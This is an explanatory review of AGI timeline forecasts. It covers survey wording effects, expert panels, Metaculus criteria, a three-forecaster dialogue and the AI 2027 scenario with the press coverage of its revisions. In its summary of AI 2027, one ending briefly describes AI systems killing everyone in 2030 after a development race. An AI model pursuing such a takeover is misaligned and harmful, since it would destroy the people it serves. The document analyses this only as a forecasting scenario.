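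For the all-tasks question, respondents who supplied years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. Fixing the years produced later dates throughout the survey, as it had in the earlier ones. Nobody knows which version is more accurate. Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight, so the published 2047 falls between one group's answer of about 2040 and the other's of about 2057.

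Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers show how the two effects combine. They give the middle response to each question, before any curve-fitting.

| What respondents read | What they supplied | Middle response |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | years until a 50% chance | 20 years |
| Every task | chance within 40 years | 50% |
| Every occupation | years until a 50% chance | 70 years |
| Every occupation | chance within 50 years | 10% |

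A typical researcher in 2023 could thus give 2043, 2063 or 2093 as the date by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at everything, depending on which form she received. In the last row, the date would be later than 2073 by an unknown amount. By most of the cutoffs that people used in 2023, twenty years was near the border between short and long timelines, and seventy years was far beyond it.

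### One survey, several headlines

The paper gives both results equal prominence, but Adamczewski found evidence that other people report the all-tasks date far more often. Someone who learns only that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" may reasonably plan on seeing it, which they would not do if they had learned only about 2116.

Another question in the survey gives some support for preferring 2047. It asked researchers how far AI in their own specialty had come towards human-level performance since they entered it. Projecting the same rate forward gave a middle estimate of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years of the all-tasks answer and far from the 93 years of the all-occupations answer. But this is a rough check, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows how many specialties have to reach human level before AI can do everything. It therefore doesn't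 justify leaving out the all-occupations estimate.

Adamczewski prefers to combine the two questions. He treats them as two measurements of one thing and takes the median of the respondents' curves, where Grace and colleagues took the mean. This gives a 50% date of 2073, with 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement. Merging is a sensible way to get a single number only if both groups were thinking of the same event, because otherwise 2073 isn't the forecast date of any particular event. His other recommendation, that people who summarise the survey quote two points of the distribution and not just the middle, is easier to accept.

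Wording can also change after the respondents have answered. Sarma and colleagues say in one chapter that the 2047 estimate was for machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The 2023 respondents were considering machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The chapter therefore makes researchers sound more sceptical than they were, because it attaches their date to a much less capable machine.

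The same review reaches a sound general conclusion, that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI dates but not all of it.

### Where expert forecasts stood in 2026

Respondents gave the AI Impacts figures in October 2023, before nearly everything that led Patel and others to change their minds. In July 2025, Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). The AI Impacts blog published a long explanation of the survey's methods in October 2025 but no new forecasts, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

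The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has more recent answers from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Every month, it questions computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round of questions from April and May 2026.

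The panel's definition of AGI is much more specific than "every task". It requires a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The system has to do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote on the same page gives a looser summary with a higher bar, "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks".)

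The institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. Under that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

To get an ordinary forecast, we multiply the conditional chance by the 80%, so the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, not 50%. The overall chance passes 50% when the conditional chance passes 62.5%, which is around 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore puts their median about seven years too early. It also leaves out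 that the panelists were forecasting a vote, which might come some time after AGI is built.

An earlier question from the panel shows how a reference to voting can lead to answers being badly misinterpreted. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, then asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. According to the critique *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the institute's report presented these percentages as the probabilities of the scenarios.

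The share of panelists who will choose a scenario is different from the probability that the scenario will happen. Suppose a respondent is certain that progress will be moderate, and also certain that 30% of the panelists will call it slow. She should answer 30% for the slow scenario, although she thinks it has no chance of happening. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because respondents estimate the probability that a majority of the panel will agree, not the size of the vote.

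The panel's dates may also have become outdated quickly. In the same round, experts predicted the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Their median was 3.4 hours. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. An overly cautious forecast on one benchmark doesn't prove that the panelists were too cautious about AGI, but they answered before most of the year's progress and half a year before the changes of mind in November.

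### Metaculus and its two kinds of general AI

Metaculus is a website that collects and combines public forecasts of future events. Its questions need verifiable outcomes, and "AGI arrives" is not specific enough to verify. Two of its most quoted questions, about the first "weakly general" AI and the first general AI, use lists of tests instead.

| | "Weakly general" AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
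| Conversation | pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test using text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large set of exam questions |
| Technical skill | reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages | solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
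| Play or physical work | explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, with suitable robotic hardware |

In a Turing test, such as the Loebner Prize contest, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. A Winograd schema is a sentence that takes everyday knowledge to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," a person knows that "it" is the trophy. The SAT is an American university entrance exam, and the AI must have seen fewer than ten past papers in training. The AI must learn the Atari game from the screen and ordinary controls in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* notes that all four tests are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person.

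In both questions, a single system has to meet every condition. Under the weak question's fine print, the system should be able to discuss its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress in the game, so that a developer can't bundle four specialised programs together. The general question can be settled by a demonstration, a credible statement from the developers that their system could pass, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

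The conditions for general AI are harder in every row, but they still don't match what most people mean by AGI, because a machine could meet all four without being able to do most jobs. Sarma and colleagues say that the site's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions. They argue that this is inherent to forecasting platforms, because a result that someone can verify is narrower than the idea behind it and therefore easier to reach, which leads to earlier dates. That is true of the exam questions, but the model car condition makes the target harder, because an AI could match people at all cognitive work and still fail for lack of a dexterous robot.

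For general AI, the median date has moved much closer since the question opened. Sarma and colleagues put it at about 2070 in 2020. Grace and colleagues give 2039 for 2023 and 2031 for 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives a slightly later median of 2033 for February 2026, with a 25% chance by 2029. That figure, too, predates the November changes of mind.

The forecast date for weakly general AI has been earlier throughout. When someone opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on a play-money betting site, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. The campaign group PauseAI quotes a median of 2027.

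PauseAI's *Timelines to AGI*, for example, answers a question about a harder event with the date for an easier one. The page opens by asking how long people expect it will take to develop "AGI or superintelligent AI", and its first answer is the 2027 estimate for weak AGI. The page does include the word "weak", but it doesn't list the tests, and few readers would guess that they include a school mathematics exam and an Atari game. The general question would have given a date about six years later, and neither question is about superintelligence. The next two answers are ranges from the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio (2028 to 2043) and Geoffrey Hinton (2028 to 2053). Listing the 2027 median beside these ranges makes it look like the start of a range on which everyone roughly agrees.

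### Has anything passed the weaker test?

People have disagreed for years about how close AI is to meeting the weaker conditions, and about which one is the obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the conversation test is the hardest, because it is the only one in which somebody is actively trying to make the machine fail. A trader in the play-money market bet against success because of the Atari game and the requirement that a single system meet all the conditions. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked why anybody was still forecasting weak AGI after Microsoft's researchers had seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Another complained that a developer could train a language model on these exact tests and satisfy the question with a system that wasn't general in any interesting sense.

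Most of this dispute disappears if the phrase "weak AGI" does. The person who thinks GPT-4 had already qualified and the trader who bet against it need not disagree about anything a model can do. Ask both whether a single system has explored all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play, and they may well give the same answer. One of them is using the ordinary meaning of the words and the other is using the site's. (The wider argument over whether AGI already exists has some of the same character.)

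That would leave a narrower but real disagreement about whether a current system could pass if somebody tried. The Metaculus date is only indirect evidence on that question. A company gains little by teaching its best model a 1980s Atari game under these exact conditions, so forecasters also have to guess when someone will try, or when a developer will say that the result is obvious.

It is also unclear how many forecasters have read the conditions, a doubt that Metaculus's own readers have raised. Some may be answering only the title. If so, the detailed conditions have not made everyone forecast the same event, much as the AI Impacts survey's wording, "feasibility, not adoption", did not make every respondent set adoption aside.

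### The same question, different people

Researchers disagree widely even when they answer the same question. In Adamczewski's tables, the middle 70% of answers from researchers who supplied years for the all-tasks question in 2023 put a 50% chance between 7 and 50 years away, or from 2030 to 2073. For all occupations, the range is 20 to 200 years, or 2043 to 2223. Among researchers who supplied probabilities instead, the middle 70% of answers for the chance that machines would do every task within 40 years ran from 10% to 95%.

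On full automation, opinion splits into camps. By 2080 and 2100 a large group of respondents has a probability near zero and another large group has one near 100%, with fewer in between. The published average falls between the camps and describes neither. (The plain average of the years is worse. For a 50% chance of full automation it comes to about 784,000 years, presumably because Grace and colleagues recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million.)

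These researchers did not realise how much they disagreed. In the survey, 44% of a sample of them said their own view on the all-tasks date differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% said "a lot". Perhaps they seldom tell their colleagues which dates they expect. People who know only that they all have "fairly long timelines" could go years without finding out that one means 2050 and another 2100.

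Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the middle response from 20 years to 70, a difference of 50 years. On the all-tasks question alone, the ends of the 15–85% range are 43 years apart. Confusing the two questions when quoting a forecast can therefore distort it about as much as picking the wrong expert. Some of the 43 years may come from people reading the same question differently, but it would be surprising if most of it did, given how much the definition specifies.

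A more recent survey also found wide disagreement, even though its question was more precise and left little room for interpretation. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report on the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 81%, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

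The date also depends on who answers. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence among people who took part in a forecasting exercise about AI progress in 2025. That is seventeen years earlier than the AI Impacts date for a milestone of the same name. But the exercise defined the milestone as AI better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work and cost. Its participants had also chosen to spend time forecasting AI, and they answered later than the AI Impacts respondents. Because the definition, the people and the survey date all differ, we can't tell how much of the gap each explains.

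Checking whose short-term predictions come true may not settle such disagreements. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group did very slightly better, but the difference was well within the range of chance. Epoch suggests this is because someone can expect AI to improve on benchmarks as fast as everyone else does and still give a late date, if he thinks benchmarks are weak evidence of whether a machine can do people's jobs. It cites Lifland and Erdil as two forecasters who differ in this way. If that is right, even a perfect record of benchmark scores won't make the two sides agree, and each needs to say what evidence would change its date.

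## Three forecasters answer one question

In November 2023, the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil spent three hours in a written conversation on LessWrong about when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people were then doing fully remotely. They tried to work out exactly what evidence would change their dates. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy at the time, Kokotajlo at OpenAI and Erdil at Epoch, and each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked the questions. He wanted to know when AI would be capable of the work, not when employers would adopt it, so slow adoption can't explain a late answer.

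Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063.

### How far the forecasts overlapped

Each forecaster gave some weight to the others' dates. Cotra put 25% on a future at least as fast as Kokotajlo's median one, and 15% on a future at least as slow as Erdil's. A reader later quoted Kokotajlo's year-by-year probabilities for AGI, which add up to 78% by the end of 2035 and leave 22% for dates around Cotra's median or later. For AGI by 2027, Kokotajlo gave 50%, Cotra 20% and Erdil 6%. Erdil also gave a one-in-three chance of waiting more than 75 years, and a one-in-five chance of waiting more than 175.

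Kokotajlo and Erdil differed by 44 percentage points on the probability of AGI by 2027, so their distributions can overlap by at most 56%. Kokotajlo's and Cotra's can overlap by at most 70%. Cotra found the gap between her 25% and Kokotajlo's 50% hard to argue about because it was so small, "literally one bit of evidence". Moving from 25% to 50% actually takes about 1.6 bits, meaning evidence three times as likely if the early date is right as if it is wrong. Two well-informed people can easily differ by that much in how they interpret the same new model.

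The nine-year gap between their medians exaggerates this difference. Habryka pointed out that AI companies had been spending little on training compared with what they could afford, so they could scale up quickly for three or four years just by paying more. After that they would have to wait for new data centres and chip factories. If AGI needs slightly more computing power than companies can add during that fast period, it arrives many years later, so even a modest disagreement about the computing power required can move a forecast by years.

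They also forecast when humanity would consume a thousand times as much energy as in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 2031 and Erdil's was 2177. Erdil said he generally distrusted arguments for conclusions that wild, while Kokotajlo thought this distrust was a worse guide than building and debating models.

### Learning unfamiliar things

Cotra and Erdil both thought that language models were bad at learning new skills from a few examples, and at transferring what they had learned to a very different field. Humans evolved to hunt antelope on the savannah, Cotra observed, and the same brain can run a company. Erdil expected the AI of 2033 to be excellent at some things and bizarrely incompetent at others, as GPT-4 was at noughts and crosses. (Readers who tried this found that it followed the rules but missed winning moves, until one of them explained the game to it in great detail.)

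They disagreed about how much the weakness mattered. Erdil saw it as a main reason to expect slow progress. Cotra thought companies could get around it by training AI directly on research, which would give it instincts for coding. She expected the remaining gaps to cause many small delays. Kokotajlo thought the weakness mattered even less, because GPT-4 could already code well and he did not believe it would take ten years to get from there to an AI that could do a remote engineer's job.

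Cotra proposed testing whether an AI trained on platform games and visual novels could play a first-person shooter decently after an hour, having never seen one before. Erdil said that a success in 2025 would move him substantially towards Cotra's view, and the same result would have moved her towards Kokotajlo's.

A more recent experiment is fairly close to Erdil's worry. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a test in which an AI agent has to measure the thermal properties of an unknown material. The agent is given a simulator but isn't told that its physics may be wrong. When the simulator lacks some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 cope reliably at their default settings. So two models can detect that the simulator is wrong and work around it. But their training data includes plenty of physics, so this is a weaker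 demonstration than the unfamiliar game would be. Cotra was right that AI could become very useful in research without learning as people do, but it is still unclear whether AI can do 99% of remote jobs that way.

### Speeding up AI research

Kokotajlo thought his team at OpenAI could improve its algorithms about ten times faster if it had AI engineers. Habryka asked why engineers would help so much if progress came mainly from computing power. Kokotajlo answered that about half of the progress came from better algorithms. Cotra agreed that AI would eventually speed up research tenfold, but she expected this to happen some time after a system first looked like an engineer, because "10x is a lot" and companies would first have to reorganise their work around AI. Erdil expected AI to help researchers without replacing them, since it might lose track of long tasks or have poor judgement about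 which ideas to try.

To find where the forecasters disagreed, Kokotajlo wrote a six-stage scenario. For each stage, the three forecasters each said how likely AGI by 2027 would be if events had followed the scenario up to that point.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of it happens | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
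| Mid-2024: it works unattended as a general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a bigger model plays some video games decently at first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Mid-2025: AI roughly doubles the productivity of AI researchers | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all of one company's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Mid-2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% surprised Cotra, who had expected him to doubt that an AI capable of AI research could do everything else. He had read "basically doing all the work" as running the whole company. If the AI did only the research, he said, he might raise his 30% slightly or not at all. Their answers for that stage depended partly on how they read the phrase. Once they had cleared that up, they found that they disagreed about whether an AI that can do AI research will soon be able to do other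 jobs. Three years later, Tadepalli raised the same question about METR's findings.

Kokotajlo has since explained that the scenario was a thought experiment and that his actual median was about a year later. Adding that year moves the stage at which AI doubles researchers' productivity to mid-2026. In autumn 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Productivity and speed of progress are different measures, but his timing looks good. Cotra's caution was also reasonable, because a doubling is far less than a tenfold increase.

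### Governments and other delays

The three hardly disagreed about government. Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would not slow AI by more than a year. Cotra included regulation among many ordinary reasons why important technologies take time. Erdil was less concerned with any particular obstacle than with those he hadn't thought of. Progress has sped up, so Kokotajlo's assumption has held so far. It would fail if the United States and China agreed on a pause.

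They disagreed much more about how to allow for unforeseen obstacles. Hofstadter's law, a joke about planning, says that things always take longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Erdil would correct for this by multiplying the expected wait, while Kokotajlo would add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that people are too optimistic when they imagine a series of steps and guess how long each will take, but that nobody halves the slope of a steady trend to allow for surprises. In the comments he added that unknown factors can also speed things up, so uncertainty should widen a forecast in both directions.

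This is a good reply to someone who is sure which trend matters, but Erdil wasn't. He gave only a 50% chance that models based on computing power would capture most of what mattered, and said he would more or less agree with Cotra if he trusted them fully. His doubts about this one kind of model can account for nearly all of the 27 years between their medians. Cotra's forecast gives about an 85% chance by 2063, Erdil's median year. If Erdil gives her forecast half the weight, the other half of his forecast needs to give only about a 15% chance by 2063 for his overall chance to be 50%.

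Three years of evidence favour the models. In Erdil's median future, AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and a leading AI company earned perhaps $30 billion a year in ten. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, after less than two years. Erdil and Barnett looked back at these predictions in 2025 in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, and Erdil called his revenue error the most informative. OpenAI was on course to triple its revenue that year to about $12 billion, and its forecast of $100 billion by 2029 no longer seemed implausible to him.

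### A bet with no money

After the dialogue, Kokotajlo and Erdil had dinner and made a bet. Kokotajlo, who trained as a philosopher and doesn't code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. They bet on when he will be able to carry out most of them with AI instead of engineers. He would design the experiments and interpret the results, and the AI would write and debug the code. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within fifteen. If it happens within four, Erdil will move towards Kokotajlo's view, and if it doesn't, Kokotajlo will move towards Erdil's. Erdil confirmed the terms.

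The forecasters bet no money on their answers. When another reader offered Kokotajlo bets of €10,000 on the date of superintelligence, he declined because he would be risking money he could use now to win money that might be worth far less to him after superintelligence arrived. He had already made about $1,000 of such bets to show he was serious, though he thought making them was irrational.

Kokotajlo is probably winning the bet, though its four years have not run out. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically decided what to do and the AI decided how, as in the bet. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. But they chose their own tasks, and many of these were presumably easier than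 a research experiment. Willison (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who says he got a first answer to a research question with only Claude Code and a few days of computing time, where he would once have asked a student. He can code, though, so his experience doesn't quite test the bet either. Only Kokotajlo can say whether "most" of his ideas have become feasible, because nobody else has the list.

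A commenter on the dialogue suggested a harder test, software projects that take a skilled person a week. He doubted that AI would manage them within four years, because language models had no long-term memory and could not explore a problem as people do. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI has to rebuild a large program without seeing its source code or using the web. AI rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly in at least one attempt. This is strong evidence against the commenter's prediction, although one success among several attempts doesn't show that AI is reliable, and an AI copying an existing program can check its work against the original.

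### Erdil's case for 2045

Later in 2025 Erdil put his median for the full automation of remote work at about twenty years. To explain why he didn't expect it sooner, he asked when the revenue of NVIDIA, whose chips run most AI, would reach the very roughly $20 trillion a year that people worldwide earn from work that could be remote. It would take seven or eight years if revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, and about 250 years if it grew by the same amount each quarter, as it had since early 2023. He chose a path in between, in which growth slows by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He based this on the revenue of internet companies, which doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled perhaps twice since, after inflation.

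The same sales figures fit all three curves, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. One reader objected that NVIDIA's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, not the work that AI does. Kokotajlo had already raised a different objection in the dialogue, and Cotra accepted it. He argued that AI companies will use AI engineers themselves well before the rest of the economy does, so AI could transform research while revenue still looked ordinary.

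Erdil therefore also had to argue against a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing many more chips. He wrote that real research is messy, and so not much easier to automate than other remote work. It also depends on experiments, which need computing power, and many improvements work only in very large systems, where experiments need the most. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithms would improve ten times faster for several months during the following decade without much growth in computing power. He admitted that his arguments were "not very strong" and that, if they failed, such a singularity was about as likely as not.

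Some people have since changed their forecasts substantially in response to new evidence. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt raises his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. But the gains that impressed him most came on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. They don't refute Erdil's point about messy research, or his point about chips if Tadepalli is right about the acceleration at Anthropic.

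Erdil's last argument starts from Moravec's paradox, which is that many things people do easily are hard for machines. Our ability to move, plan and adapt evolved over a very long time, but evolution has done almost nothing to improve our chess. Computers needed about 100,000 times more effective computing power to go from average club player to world champion. Erdil infers from this wide range among humans that evolution never refined the skill. Nearly everyone can carry out a simple plan when circumstances change, so he expects that to be much harder to automate than mathematics, which few people do well. In early 2025, Claude could recite the route through a Pokémon game but still took about 72 hours to get out of one cave.

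He expected such skills to need a lot of computing power as well. He estimated that AI would have more processing power than all human brains combined in about twenty years, if the world was by then spending $10 trillion a year on data centres. This agrees with his other estimate, but it assumes that an AI worker needs about as much computation as a brain, and nobody knows whether that is true.

Barnett, by then his colleague at Epoch, largely accepted the paradox. He had found that an AI agent would get stuck in a loop on a web page when a chatbot could probably have told it which button to press. Agents soon became more useful to programmers. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

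Outside programming, the evidence is more mixed. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers judge AI on text-based tasks from many jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, at a minimally acceptable quality. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher asked AI for an interactive version of an economic model and got one that worked but had too many errors to use. He gives even odds that AI will succeed on the first attempt by late 2027. Both results suggest that Erdil was right about the order in which AI would acquire skills but underestimated the pace.

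### What the three have said since

Cotra shortened her timelines substantially in early 2025, to somewhere between her old view and Kokotajlo's. AI was mastering programming tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. But she had also expected to have an assistant that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it, and she still had none. She wrote that if she had also had such an assistant, she would have agreed with Kokotajlo. Later that year, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discussed a possible reason for the delay: such products have to fail in real use before developers can fix them, and few people want to use them while they still fail.

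In early 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027. He then shifted to later dates, and later moved partway back toward earlier ones. By the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he expected the automated coder in mid-2028.

Erdil's median has moved from about 2063 to 2055, then 2045, and most recently 2040, for a milestone at least as demanding. After the first move, Barnett asked him why he didn't "update all the way", since a forecaster who can predict the direction of his next change of mind should make the change now. Erdil answered that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to suspect a bias. Even three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way. But a median should drift slightly later with every year that passes without the event, so each move means that AI did better than he had expected. According to FutureSearch's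 *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), several other forecasters moved to later dates during 2025, but everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one.

By Chalmers's test, the dispute in 2023 was substantive. The three had agreed on an event and on what counted as reaching it, and Erdil's median was still ten times as far away as Kokotajlo's. They could also name their main disagreements, which were whether AI that is good at research would soon be good at other work and how far to trust a model of progress. In November 2026 Kokotajlo and Erdil were still more than thirty percentage points apart on whether AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. The labels would have fit Cotra worst. Her thirteen-year forecast was "short" by the fifteen-year cutoff that a LessWrong commenter used in 2025, which would have grouped her with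 Kokotajlo. But she thought his median scenario was only half as likely as he did, and she shared Erdil's doubts about how well AI learns.

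## AI 2027 and the reports that its authors had changed their minds

In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do almost any remote job was 2027. He left OpenAI the next year and founded the AI Futures Project, where he and four co-authors turned his expectations into a story, which they published in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might overtake people within three years. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Vice President JD Vance read the story, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

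AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented company that stands in for the leading American AI developers. Its AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In early 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up further. AI passes the human level in the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence around the end of the year. The story has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and the AI kills everyone in 2030. In the more hopeful one, they slow down.

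The group extrapolated trends, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than a hundred people. They called the result their best guess, but also "one of many possible futures".

### What the authors expected

Hardly anyone involved thought events would probably go this fast. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group started its first draft, but in February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the forecast as a narrative, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they didn't move the story too because Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the single most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.

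Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. He also worked on a separate forecast of when the first big step in the story, a "superhuman coder", would arrive. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast* gives medians for that step of 2028 from the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic, 2030 from Lifland, and 2033 from Schwarz's own company, FutureSearch. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025) assumes no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply problem.

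Alexander suggested thinking of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review on LessWrong, found nobody connected with the project who expected the pace the story describes, except perhaps Jurkovic.

The dates in a detailed scenario tend to be earlier than its authors' median forecasts, which one reader explained by comparing a scenario to a project plan. Someone may expect a project to take six months, though the steps she can list add up to four. The other two months are for delays that she expects but can't name. A scenario has no obvious place for unnamed delays, so its dates come out early. Its other details are even less certain. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving the story's specific goals for its AI perhaps a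 10% or 20% chance.

### What the public heard

Kokotajlo himself sometimes left the uncertainty out. A New York Times column, reprinted as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), quotes him predicting that AI will be "better than humans at everything" by about the end of 2027. He gives no probability, and the date is earlier than his median. The columnist also wrote that the authors expected AI to surpass human intelligence in two to three years, which roughly matched Kokotajlo's view but not that of Lifland, who was at the same meeting.

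Others made the forecast sound more definite. Ross Douthat introduced Kokotajlo on the podcast Interesting Times as a "herald of the apocalypse" and said the forecast suggested that some kind of machine god might be with us by 2027. The local paper Cityview covered the scenario in *We will all be dead by 2030* (2025), a headline that is true of only one of the two endings.

AI 2027 had a footnote on its front page saying that its authors' medians were somewhat later than 2027, and Alexander subtitled his announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But they didn't explain in the main text until November 2025 that 2027 had been their mode.

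### The project's milestones

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, which forecasts a series of separately defined milestones. The group uses "AGI" only as a loose name for the whole series.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder (the headline milestone in April 2025) | match an AGI company whose coders are all as good as its best one, work 30 times faster and have 30 copies each |
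| Automated Coder | replace the company's whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | replace its researchers too, and choose experiments as well as the best of them |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the typical one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the typical professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

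An AI counts as an Automated Coder if a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. An AI could pass this test while the engineers were still useful, because the test compares AI alone with people alone. The Superhuman AI Researcher has a similar test. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is closest to what most people mean by AGI, and the group treats the two as equivalent when it tracks its forecasts over time. In the model, this kind of AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and a large technology company's resources.

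### "Rolled back his timeline"

In January 2026 several newspapers reported the new model as a retreat. The Guardian's article, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It said that AI would now probably code autonomously in the early 2030s, not in 2027, and that superintelligence would arrive in 2034. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* described "about a three-year delay" but also gave 2034 for superintelligence, about six years later than in the original story.

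Inc's article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), was the least accurate. It began by claiming Kokotajlo had predicted that the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, AI has only recently begun to take over programming at that point.

The group replied on 27 January in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The group also objected to a Washington Post article headlined "The world has a few more years" and complained that some reporters had implied it was ever confident about 2027. Most reporters had also compared the mode of the group's old forecast with a date that the new model produced when every setting had its median value. They had presented that date as Kokotajlo's, although the model's website used Lifland's settings by default.

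The size of the change depends heavily on which dates one compares.

| Comparison | April 2025 | December 2025 or January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, in the press | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Superhuman Coder, in models with Lifland's settings | January 2027 | December 2031 | 5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3½ years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | 2½ years |
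| Kokotajlo's mode for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |

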